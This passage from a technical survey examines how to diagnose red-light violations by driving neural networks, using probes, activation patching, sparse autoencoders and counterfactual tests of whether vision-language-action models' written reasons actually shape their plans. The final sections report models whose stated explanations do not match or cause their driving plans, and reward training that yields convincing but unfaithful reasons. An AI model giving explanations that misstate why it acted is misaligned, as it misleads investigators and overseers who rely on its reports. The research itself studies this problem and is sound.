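$F$ ignores the direction of a change in the plan, so a plan that speeds up towards a red light can score as high as one that stops. In the Check-Up's scenes at recorded speed, SimLingo's plan moved closer to the pedestrian in 32 cases and further away in 13. A score based only on the size of the response would have ranked SimLingo first.

For red lights, *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses measures that do have a direction. It counts plans that overshoot the stop line on red and plans that stop wrongly on green, and it measures the error in speed at the line. When the researchers changed how they trained their policy, overshoots fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The plans' average distance from the human path also improved, so anyone using that measure alone would have missed the extra false stops.

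If changing the traffic light for the car's lane doesn't change the plan, even a careful series of edits can't show whether the network failed to detect the light or detected it but didn't use it. Telling these causes apart requires access to the network's activations.

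## Reading and altering the network's internal activity

Cars don't normally save a network's activations, but an engineer can recompute them by running the same version of the network on the saved camera frames and ego status. This requires the network's trained parameters, so in practice only the developer or researchers studying a published model can do it.

A single layer can produce thousands of unlabelled numbers per frame, and some methods only suggest where among them information about the traffic light might be. Methods that change an activation and measure the effect on the plan give much better evidence of a cause.

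### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map colours each part of the camera image by its estimated influence on the network's output. The simplest kind uses a gradient:

$$s_p = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Here $y$ is an output, such as the planned distance, and $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$. A large $s_p$ means a tiny change in the pixel would change the output a lot. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses gradients at a later layer and produces a coarser map.

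A heat map that is bright on the traffic light doesn't prove that the network used the light. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites tests in which many heat maps stayed the same after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, so those maps can't have shown what the trained network had learned. The paper also cites a case in which Grad-CAM highlighted road edges that a driving policy never used.

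Even an accurate gradient only describes how the network's output responds to tiny changes in brightness, while turning a light from red to green changes many pixels by a large amount at once. A gradient map that highlights the light also doesn't show whether the network processed it as red or green.

Motzkus and Bernhard describe further problems with heat maps from their work on GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate plans. A heat map can hardly show the influence of weather or lighting, and it doesn't show the influence of ego status. In GTRS, the structure of the image network produces high values in the centre of the map. Distant traffic lights often appear there, so an engineer could mistake this artefact for attention to a light.

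Maps for GTRS's traffic-light score are especially hard to interpret because the network gives a plan the highest score if the scene has no traffic light. A high score reflects a lack of evidence for a violation, so the map has no particular object to highlight. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend studying the scenes with the lowest scores instead.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tried to make heat maps more useful by adding a training loss that encourages different internal feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. Some of the resulting heat maps highlight distant traffic lights, and the policy committed fewer infractions in CARLA. They describe these two results as correlated. The extra loss could have improved the driving without making any particular heat map correctly show what caused a decision.

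A heat map is more convincing when a second test supports it. Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the rear camera to the output of the iPad network, and removing that camera's images left the internal features they monitored unchanged. Together, these results are good evidence that the network does not use its rear camera.

### Probes for the colour of the light

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. A linear probe for a red light computes

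$$\hat{p}(\text{red}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The engineer trains the probe on frames with a known light colour and tests it at other junctions. If it works there, the activations contain something from which a simple formula can tell red from green. If it fails, the colour may be missing, or the network may represent it in a way that a linear formula can't read.

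That "something" could be a car stopping ahead, for example, rather than the light. In the earlier example of 2,000 approaches to a junction, a probe that detected only a car stopping ahead would classify 98.5% of the approaches correctly. To rule this out, the engineer can test the probe on pairs of images that differ only in the light. The car-detecting probe would give the same answer for both images in each pair and score 50%.

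Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used pairs of this kind from CARLA. They probed every layer of five small vision-language models, one in two versions, for the presence, number, relative position and orientation of objects. They could read presence from the middle of the image encoder to the last layer, but often could not read orientation. Readability fell quickly with distance, which is a concern for traffic lights because they are small and a car has to respond to them from far away. They did not test light colour, however.

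The study distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, a probe can't read the necessary information from the activations. In a cognitive failure, the probe can read it but the model still answers the question wrongly. The models in this study answered questions and did not plan paths, but an engineer needs the same distinction when a driving policy runs a red light.

Probes can also show when information becomes available. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict where nearby cars would be one to four seconds later. They compared each probe with one trained on the network's raw input, to distinguish information the network had computed from information already in the input. In runs that ended in a collision, the signal for cars close by became clearly stronger only in the last second, too late to avoid the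 crash.

An engineer could do the same for a traffic light. If red becomes readable in the network's activity only 20 metres before the line, a car travelling at 14 m/s has to brake at 4.9 m/s² to stop at the line, even if it reacts immediately. Jeon and colleagues' results provide no evidence about traffic lights, because their policies received the positions of other cars instead of camera images, and two of the three trained only on scenes without traffic lights.

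In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three published planners to predict whether the car would crash, leave its route, run a red light or miss a stop sign within two seconds. On DriveTransformer, one of these planners, the probe ranked a frame from just before a failure above an ordinary frame 83% of the time, compared with 72% for a monitor that checked whether recent plans and controls were consistent. With the alarm set to sound on at most 5% of ordinary frames, the probe warned of about half of the failures.

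The probe could be useful as a warning system, but it explains little about why a car ran a light. A version that used only the activations for the car's own motion and plan gave as much warning time as the full probe. The alarm before a red-light violation could therefore depend on the car's speed and not on the light. Liang and colleagues describe the scores as associations, not causal explanations.

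### Information that is present but unused

Even a perfect probe can't show that the plan depends on what the probe reads, as *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) points out. Suppose a network plans how far to travel in the next four seconds with the formula

$$d = 4v - c\,r$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $r$ is an activation equal to 1 for a red light and 0 for a green one. At 10 m/s, stopping 24 metres ahead requires $c = 16$. If training has produced $c = 0.5$, the car plans to travel 39.5 metres and drives through the light. A probe reads the colour from $r$ with 100% accuracy in both networks.

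Alpamayo-1.5's activations revealed stationary obstacles, yet most of its plans ran into them. Training a network to represent a traffic light more clearly may therefore do little by itself. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar and colleagues trained reserved positions in the network to hold the state of the light and stop line, but left the part that produces the path unchanged. Even with extra weight on braking scenes in training, the share of plans that overshot the line on red fell by only half a percentage point.

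### Switching activations off and swapping them

To test whether a plan depends on an activation, the engineer has to change the activation. In an ablation, the engineer sets it to zero, or to its average over many scenes, and then runs the rest of the network. The average is usually safer because the network may never produce a zero there, in which case the plan could change simply because the later layers received an unfamiliar value.

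Activation patching replaces the activation with its value from another run. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) sets out the steps, which an engineer could apply to a traffic light as follows:

1. Run the network on an image with a red light and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same image with the light edited to green.
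3. Run the green image again, but replace one activation, or a group of them, with the values from the red run.
4. Measure how far the plan moves towards the plan for red.

Suppose the policy plans to travel 24 metres on red and 40 metres on green. With the red activations patched into the green run, it plans 28 metres. The patch has reproduced this share of the light's effect:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{green}}}{d_{\text{red}} - d_{\text{green}}} = \frac{28-40}{24-40} = 0.75$$

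The engineer should also patch in the opposite direction, from green to red. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does this for vision-language models naming the colour of an oddly coloured object, such as a blue strawberry. It reports the share of images in which patching a component changes the answer, so a value of 0.33 means that the patch switched the answer from the usual colour to the visible one in a third of the images.

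After finding a component that matters in a scene where the policy stops, the engineer can return to the frame of the violation, probe that component for the red light, and then patch in its values from the stopping scene.

| Probe reads red in the violation frame | Plan after the patch | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | Stops | The network missed the light, but its later layers can respond to one |
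| Yes | Stops | The network registered the light too weakly, or in a form the later layers don't use |
| Yes | Drives on | Something else, such as the car's speed, outweighs the light |
| No | Drives on | The network has both faults, or the component isn't the one that matters here |

The car's speed and distance to the stop line should be similar in the two scenes. Otherwise the patch may also carry over information that the car was already slowing, and the network may plan a stop for that reason. Patching in values from a matching green-light scene is a useful control, because it shouldn't make the car stop.

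A patch may have no effect because it covers too few positions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared vision-language models' runs on images such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Language model researchers usually patch only the last position in the sequence, but this didn't work here because visual information is spread over many image positions. Patching the whole sequence gave very different results. An engineer who patched only one position in a vision-language-action model could wrongly conclude that the traffic light had no effect on the plan.

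Thorough patching takes a lot of compute because each layer and position needs its own run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes. A network with 30 layers and 1,000 image positions would need 30,000 runs for one pair of images. Motzkus and Bernhard save time by using gradients to estimate the effect of every internal feature at once, then testing only the most promising ones individually.

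In the best driving example of changing activations, Jeon and colleagues altered a policy's internal representation of one nearby vehicle by adding the direction their probe associated with a different future position. They then used another probe to read the policy's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for an imitation-trained policy, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for a trajectory-prediction model.

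In most of these cases, the researchers had moved the other car's predicted path into the policy's own. Only 34 of the 181 cases tested whether correcting a wrong prediction improved the plan. The researchers also measured changes in a plan decoded from activations, not in the car's driving. Still, the experiment shows that information about other vehicles influenced these policies' plans, which a probe alone could not have shown.

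### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what the engineer already thought to look for. Another difficulty is that a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more features than it has activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. In simplified form, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(E x), \qquad \hat{x} = D z$$

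where $x$ is the list of activations, $E$ turns it into a list of feature values, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. $D$ then rebuilds the activations from the few features that remain. Training adjusts $E$ and $D$ to minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. Gagvani and colleagues, for example, use 384 features, of which at most 24 are active in any frame.

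This training doesn't assign meanings to features, so people usually name them by looking at the images that activate them most strongly. If those images show cars waiting at junctions, the feature could represent a car ahead, a queue, a red light or low speed. Motzkus and Bernhard say that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible.

The autoencoder can also change how the policy drives. Motzkus and Bernhard inserted one into GTRS so that the planner used the reconstructed activations $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction captured more than 99% of the variance in the original activations, but the planner's overall NAVSIM score fell from 0.524 to 0.496, so the lost variance evidently mattered for driving.

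### The car-ahead feature in GTRS

GTRS has a separate output for each part of its score, including traffic-light compliance, so Motzkus and Bernhard could measure how much each feature affected each output. One group of features was most active when a car was ahead. When GTRS scored plans likely to hit that car, these features had a much stronger effect on the collision outputs, as expected if they represent a car ahead.

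One of them, feature 58, also affected the traffic-light output. Motzkus and Bernhard believe the network has learned to associate a close lead car with traffic lights because the two often occur together. This is the most direct evidence so far that a planner's traffic-light output can depend on the car ahead.

This evidence has three weaknesses. The images that activate feature 58 may contain red lights, so the feature could partly represent the light. The method also keeps a connection if it is strong compared with the strongest one for the same output. Since the traffic-light output probably varies little between scenes, even a tiny influence could qualify. Finally, an effect on one part of the score may not change the plan GTRS chooses. An engineer could test all three by removing the lead car from images with a visible red light, then checking whether feature 58, the traffic-light score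 and the chosen plan change.

### Three features switched off

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting features 177, 59 and 71 to zero. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and also affected several outputs. They did not zero feature 58, so the experiment does not test the finding about the car ahead.

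| NAVSIM measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The overall score rose by 0.096, or by 0.069 compared with the original planner without an autoencoder. Progress fell by 0.10, and in the examples moderate plans replaced fast, risky ones, so the policy may simply have become more cautious.

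The paper reports no control that switched off three random features. Without one, we can't tell whether these particular features were harmful or whether many disturbances that shorten the plans would raise the score. With nothing switched off, the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 as the size of this type of autoencoder and the number of active features varied. The 0.593 result is above that range, which is some evidence of a real effect. A fair test would switch off many random sets of three similarly active features and also compare the result with plans that are merely slower.

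The experiment provides almost no evidence about red lights, because compliance was already 0.9987 and even a perfect repair could have added only 0.0013. The actual change was 0.0002, or about two scenes in 10,000.

### Features that respond to a red light

Gagvani and colleagues' planner suits the question better because they edited the lights. The planner gathers all its information about the scene in one list of 384 activations, called the query. The query starts with only the car's past motion and route command, and the network adds information from the image in four steps. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the query after each step and mostly studied the last one.

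Many of the features fell into four groups, and the features within each group tended to be active together. These groups alone were enough to identify the route command with 98.3% accuracy. The query contains the route command from the start, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

To measure how much the features depend on the image, the researchers ran 9,000 images with each combination of three route commands and two artificial histories, one stationary and one moving. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

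| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route command and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The last row covers cases where the effect of an image depends on the other inputs. For example, a red light might change the network's features more when the car is moving than when it is parked. The image therefore contributed to about a third of the variation, while the other two thirds came from the route command and past motion alone.

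These shares depend on the inputs the researchers chose. If the two speeds had been closer together, the share for past motion would have been smaller and the share for the image larger. The image's share also includes every difference between the 9,000 scenes, from buildings to weather, so it doesn't show how much of the variation came from traffic lights. A feature that varies little could still decide whether the car stops.

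The edits from green to red, which changed only the image, give more specific evidence. Certain features responded strongly, and in the published examples the plan changed too. This shows that the image can affect both the features and the plan, but it doesn't show that the features changed the plan.

To test that link, Gagvani and colleagues took the features that had responded most to three edits that should make a car stop: turning a light red, adding a stop sign and adding a pedestrian. They raised one feature at a time and measured how much the planned braking increased. If a feature passes on the signal to stop and rises after an edit, raising it by hand should also increase braking. The direction matched in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.172.

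A correlation of 0.172 means that the response to the edit accounts for about 3% of the variation in the braking effect. The 61% match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the match expected by chance isn't necessarily 50%. If 70% of features rose after the edits and 70% increased braking, the two directions would match by chance in $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of cases. Gagvani and colleagues call the effects moderate and acknowledge that some visually responsive features don't have a clear effect on braking.

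The method may explain part of the weakness. The researchers raised each feature in the scenes where it was most active, which were not necessarily the edited scenes. They also changed one feature at a time, although a red light may act through several together. An engineer could take a scene edited from green to red, restore every feature that changed to the value it had when the light was green, and check whether the car's plan is again to drive on. As a control, they would do the same with an equal number of other features.

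Some features reliably control braking. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. But it belongs to the group associated with fast driving on straight roads, so there is no reason to call it a red-light feature. An engineer also can't assume that a feature controls whatever it usually accompanies. For the curvature of the path, the effect of raising a feature matched the direction of its natural association in only 40% of cases.

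Another experiment by Gagvani and colleagues shows that a fault can lie in the choice between plans. The planner proposes 50 paths and a scorer chooses one. The researchers trained a small additional network to correct the scores using the autoencoder's features, which reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%. Using the original activations instead reduced it by 2.74%, so the autoencoder added little. In one example, the original scorer chose a path that accelerated into a junction on red, while the corrected scorer chose one that kept the car still. Since the correction can't create new paths, the safe one must already have been among the 50. All of these results are open-loop, and nobody has tested whether the corrected planner runs fewer red lights when it drives.

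### CADET's score for unjustified reliance

CADET, which Guo and colleagues used to audit SparseDrive by deleting one detected object at a time, combines this form of ablation with a rule about which objects should matter. Dividing each object's effect on the plan by the largest effect in the frame gives an influence $\tilde{I}_i$ between 0 and 1. CADET then estimates physical relevance:

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

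Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi_i$ is how far the object overlaps the car's path, $\tau_i$ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and $\omega_i$ is a weight for the type of object. The score for unjustified reliance is essentially

$$\text{PCR}_i = \tilde{I}_i\,(1-\rho_i)$$

CADET sets the score to zero if $\rho_i$ is at least 0.6, so it never flags a clearly relevant object. It flags any other object that scores above 0.5. The full formula can also raise the score of objects whose influence varies between environments, but an audit of single frames can't measure this variation.

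Guo and colleagues first tested the score on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner with two faults they had built in. It braked for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. The first four rows below use the average values for each kind of object. The last row describes a hypothetical traffic light.

| Object | Influence | Physical relevance | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
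| Car in the path or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 | No |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | No |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Red light that makes the car stop | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

Of the objects CADET flagged, 95% were ones the planner relied on without good reason, and CADET found 89% of all such objects, for an F1 score (which combines the two rates) of 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone scored 0.50, because real hazards also strongly influence the planner. The test somewhat favours CADET, because the artificial planner braked for objects in its path or about to collide with it, and CADET judges relevance by the same criteria.

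Real scenes have no labels marking which objects the planner should ignore. On 81 real frames, CADET flagged 1.63 objects per frame in SparseDrive, compared with 2.26 for influence alone. Suppressing the flagged objects increased the plan's average distance from the human path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that distance from the human path doesn't reflect changes in what a planner relies on. But the results are also consistent with the suppression doing nothing useful, and only a closed-loop test could show whether it makes the car drive better.

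For every object, CADET needs a position, size, speed, type and confidence, along with an internal representation of the object that the engineer can remove. SparseDrive provides these, but a network that goes straight from images to waypoints doesn't, and neither does Gagvani and colleagues' planner, which mixes the whole scene into a single query. Even in SparseDrive, CADET can't audit an object that the detector missed.

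The last row of the table shows why the method doesn't carry over to traffic lights. A light hangs above or beside the road, so it doesn't overlap the car's path, and the car will never collide with it. Both $\pi_i$ and $\tau_i$ are therefore zero, so the light's physical relevance is also zero, however confident the detector is. If the car stops because of the light, CADET gives the light the highest possible score. Suppressing it, as CADET does with flagged objects, could then make the car run the light.

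CADET would also fail to detect a policy that stops at red lights only because the car ahead stops. That car is in the path and has high physical relevance, so its score is zero.

To cover traffic lights, Guo and colleagues' rule would need a counterpart based on traffic law. A light that governs the car's lane would get a relevance of 1, and every other light 0. The score could then flag a policy that follows the neighbouring lane's signal. But someone would first have to detect each light and assign it to a lane. A modular pipeline logs this information, but most end-to-end policies don't provide it.

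## Whether the model's own explanation can be trusted

Some vision-language-action models write a reason, such as "stop for the red light", before they output a plan. An investigator can read this text without access to the network's activations, and it appears to record the intermediate step that other end-to-end policies don't show. It is useful as evidence of a cause only if the plan depends at least partly on the stated reason.

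### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a plan

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a two-part design. A language model receives the camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short reason. A smaller network then generates the plan by refining random numbers over several steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, from which the software calculates the path. At every step, the smaller network has access to the language model's stored internal results for the images, the motion and the reason.

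If $x$ stands for the images and motion, $c$ for the reason and $a$ for the plan, the model samples from

$$p(c, a \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(a \mid c, x)$$

The plan can depend on the reason, because $c$ appears in the last term. But $x$ appears there too, so the generator could produce the plan from the images and motion alone.

The model learned to write reasons from about 700,000 labelled video segments. Labellers, some human and some language models, first picked out possible causes in the two seconds before a driving decision. They then checked what the driver did in the next six seconds and wrote a sentence linking cause and action. The training text is therefore a labeller's guess about why a human driver acted.

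Two of the labelling rules affect how to interpret the reason the model gives after a violation. Labellers had to prefer the most immediate cause, so if a car was queuing at a red light, they named the stopped car ahead and not the light. Human labellers also discarded clips with illegal or unsafe driving. The model was therefore trained on few, if any, human-written reasons for running a red light, and will probably give a reason that fits lawful driving even when its plan breaks the law.

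### Three possible relations between text and plan

The model's explanation may influence its plan. Or the image may determine both, so that they usually agree although neither affects the other. Or the explanation may be unrelated to the plan, for example because the model writes a stock phrase at every junction.

Two experiments distinguish these possibilities. In the first, the tester replaces the reason with one with a different meaning and keeps the image fixed. In the second, the tester removes the relevant object from the image and lets the model write a new reason and plan.

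| Relation | Reason replaced, image fixed | Object removed from the image |
|---|---|---|
| The text shapes the plan | The plan follows the new reason | Text and plan change together |
| Both follow from the image | The plan stays the same | Text and plan change together |
| The text is unrelated | The plan stays the same | Text and plan change separately, or only one changes |

Neither experiment is enough alone, since each has two rows with the same result. A real model's plan can also depend on both the light and the text. Suppose a policy plans to travel 24 metres with a red light and "stop" text, and 40 metres with a green light and "drive on" text. It plans 27 metres with a red light and "drive on" text, and 37 metres with a green light and "stop" text. Changing the text changes the planned distance by 3 metres and changing the light changes it by 13, so the text has some effect, but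 not enough to decide whether the car stops.

### Replacing the reason

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu and colleagues, KAIST, South Korea, October 2026) applies both experiments to four models. The researchers tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset built on nuScenes, and AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 on 349 events from NVIDIA's recordings. They ran each test with three random seeds.

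They changed each model's reason in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with dots of the same length, inserted the decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision into a different one, or negated it with a fixed template. A plan may also shift merely because the wording is different, so they measured how far it moved after a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted that:

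$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

$D$ is the average distance between two plans, and $a_{\text{own}}$ is the plan the model makes with its own reason. For scale, the last column of the table shows how far blanking the cameras moved the plan. All values are in metres.

| Model | Deleted | Dots | Another scene's decision | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blank |
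|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA data | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text where the reason usually goes, but what the text means affects their plans much less than whether it is there. ORION's design may explain this, because its planner receives a special internal summary instead of the written words. That explanation doesn't apply to AutoVLA, which generates its plan as a continuation of the text. Its plan still changes more when dots replace the reason than when the reason calls for a different manoeuvre.

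Of the four, only Alpamayo-1.5 clearly changes its plan in response to all three changes of meaning. According to Manalu and colleagues, it differs from the released Alpamayo-R1 only because it was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation. That training plausibly explains the difference in response, but comparing two models isn't enough to confirm it. Deleting the reason hardly changes Alpamayo-1.5's plan, presumably because the images and motion already contain the information the reason would have added.

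Even for Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect is about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking is a drastic change, so an effect a fifth as large could still matter. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the plan by 2.1 metres on average, which gives a better idea of the size. At 10 m/s, changing from driving on to stopping within 24 metres would move the end of a 6.4-second plan by 40 metres. Many of the rewritten decisions involved much smaller changes, such as moving over within the lane. But with an average of 2.1 metres, at most about one plan in twenty could have switched from driving on to a full stop.

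### Removing the object, and checking the stated direction

In the second experiment, the researchers erased from the image the object mentioned in the model's reason, such as a stopped truck. They had usable edits for 157 objects from Alpamayo-1.5's reasons, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's. None of the new reasons described the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the image.

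The plans did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described moving right because of a stopped truck. After the researchers erased the truck, the text described moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed almost the same. The study gives examples of such mismatches but no count. The researchers erased only objects mentioned in the model's text, so the experiment can't reveal unmentioned objects that influenced the plan. Cercola and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they turned a stopped vehicle broadside.

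In a simpler check that needs no editing, Manalu and colleagues took the scenes where a model's stated reason mentioned going left or right and looked at which side the plan ended on.

| Model | Plan ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" plans |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
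| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the check may be unfair to them. The published Alpamayo examples are mostly small sideways moves around an obstacle. A car that moves half a metre right still ends up on the left if the road bends left, or if the car then returns to a lane that drifts left. AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests that many of its scenes were turns at junctions, where the side is obvious.

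AutoVLA's result is more useful to an investigator because it shows that agreement between a model's stated reason and its plan does not prove that the reason caused the plan. AutoVLA's text and plan agree about 90% of the time, but changing the meaning of the text hardly changes the plan. Both probably follow from the images and driving instruction that AutoVLA receives.

### Questions about causes in CausalDriveBench

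*CausalDriveBench*, from September 2026, tests whether models can answer questions about causes, and whether their plans change when a question changes the scene. One question might be whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The benchmark has 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, all based on nuScenes. The paper tests ten driving models and three general vision-language models.

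The best score was 70.6%, by the general model Cosmos-Reason-2; random guessing would score 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5, which builds on a model from the same family, scored 36.9%. The benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong, and NVIDIA trained Alpamayo to drive, not to answer test questions, so a low score doesn't mean that the reasons it writes while driving are equally poor. But it is a good reason not to question such a model after a crash and treat its answers as evidence.

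Among the 13 models, those that answered more questions correctly did not plan better paths (the correlation was about −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether a model's text affects its plan.

The altered scenes test this more directly. When a question described a changed scene, Orion's plan stayed practically the same in 98.7% of cases, SimLingo's in 80.4% and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34.0%. WiseAD did best, changing its plan suitably in 48.7% of cases. *CausalDriveBench* treats an unchanged plan as a failure, but only the question described the change. The cameras still showed the original scene, and I want a car to rely on its cameras when a sentence contradicts them.

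### The green-light masking test

*CausalDriveBench* gave models contradictory reasons in a single scene, where the car accelerates straight through a junction on green. One of the five inserted reasons was that a pedestrian is approaching the crosswalk, and another was that the signal has turned red and the car must brake at once. The other three were that the car should accelerate through, that it should turn left, and that it should turn right. *CausalDriveBench* also repeated the test with the camera images, the car's motion history, or both hidden. If the text shapes the plan, the five reasons should produce five clearly different paths.

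| Available besides the text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo-1.5 | Two general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and motion | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Motion only | Some effect | No effect | Unusable paths |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect | Unusable paths |

Alpamayo-1.5 continued through the junction even when the inserted reason called for emergency braking at a red light. This is defensible when the images were visible, because the light was actually green. But the text still made no difference when images and motion were both hidden and it was the only remaining description of the scene. OpenREAD did use the text when images and motion were hidden.

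This result seems to contradict Manalu and colleagues, who found that Alpamayo-1.5's plans do respond to the meaning of the text. The difference is probably due partly to measurement. They averaged over 349 events and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, while the masking test compares drawn curves for a single scene, where a shift of half a metre is easy to overlook. The masking test would also appear to show no effect if the testers had inserted the text incorrectly. OpenREAD's response doesn't rule out such a mistake for Alpamayo, which has a separate plan generator. The larger study deserves more weight, and its figures indicate that the text has a real but small influence.

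### The case for written reasons

Models that write reasons for their actions can drive better. NVIDIA compared small versions of its model on difficult scenes, scoring the best of six plans from each. The average error was 0.994 metres for a version trained only on paths and 0.868 metres for one trained to write reasons. A third version, trained to write brief action labels such as "gentle decelerate", had an error of 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain did not require reasons. In 75 simulated closed-loop scenarios, the car left the road 11% of the time with reasons and 17% without. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error.

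These models were trained separately, so they have the weakness that the KAIST researchers found in earlier work by Song and colleagues. Learning to write about construction barriers may improve how a network processes images of them, so the car could drive better even if the text had no effect on its decisions on the road.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) avoided this problem by running the same Alpamayo-R1 network with and without its text on 1,996 scenes. Path error was 11.8% lower on average when the model wrote its reason. They switched the text off by limiting it to a single token, and acknowledge that this changes more than the reasoning. A network that has always had a sentence there may plan worse without one, whatever the sentence means. In the KAIST results, deleting Alpamayo-R1's text moved the plan by 0.22 metres, but replacing it with dots moved the plan by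 only 0.03 metres.

They also found that a changed reason can serve as a warning. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images and compared each plan with the one for the clean image. The plans differed by 4.1 metres when the wording of the reason stayed the same and by 21.8 metres when it changed. These figures appear to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path. If so, the typical gaps per point are about 0.5 and 2.7 metres.

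One would expect this if both the text and the plan follow from the image, because a badly degraded image disturbs both. Chance may also contribute, because the model draws random numbers while writing, so a reason of a different length could give the plan generator a different random start. The warning also misses many cases. Under the heaviest noise, the plan shifted by more than 5 metres in 70.6% of scenes, but the reason changed in only 52.7%, so in at least 17.9% of scenes the plan shifted that far while the wording of the reason stayed the same.

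The strongest argument for trusting the explanation is that developers can train the model to make its text and plan agree. NVIDIA did this with reinforcement learning. Software translates the plan into simple actions such as "stop" or "steer left", extracts the intended action from the text, and gives a reward of 1 only if both speed and steering match. The model gets a separate reward, from 0 to 5, for the quality of its stated reason.

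| Training | Grade of the reason | Agreement of text and plan | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for good reasons and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| The same, plus a safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

In the second row, rewarding good reasons alone made the explanations much more convincing but less consistent with the driving, so judging a model by its explanations can mislead. Adding the consistency reward corrected this mismatch and reduced the path error. Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left the link between reasoning and planning weak, but they rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the right text format, not agreement between the reasoning and the plan.

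At an agreement of 0.85, the text and plan still differ, or the software can't interpret the text, in about one case in seven. The reward is also the same whether training changes the plan to fit the text or the text to fit the plan. It depends only on whether the stated action matches the plan, so a model that stops the car because of a lorry ahead still gets the full reward for writing "stop for the red light".

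### Reading a recorded reason after a violation

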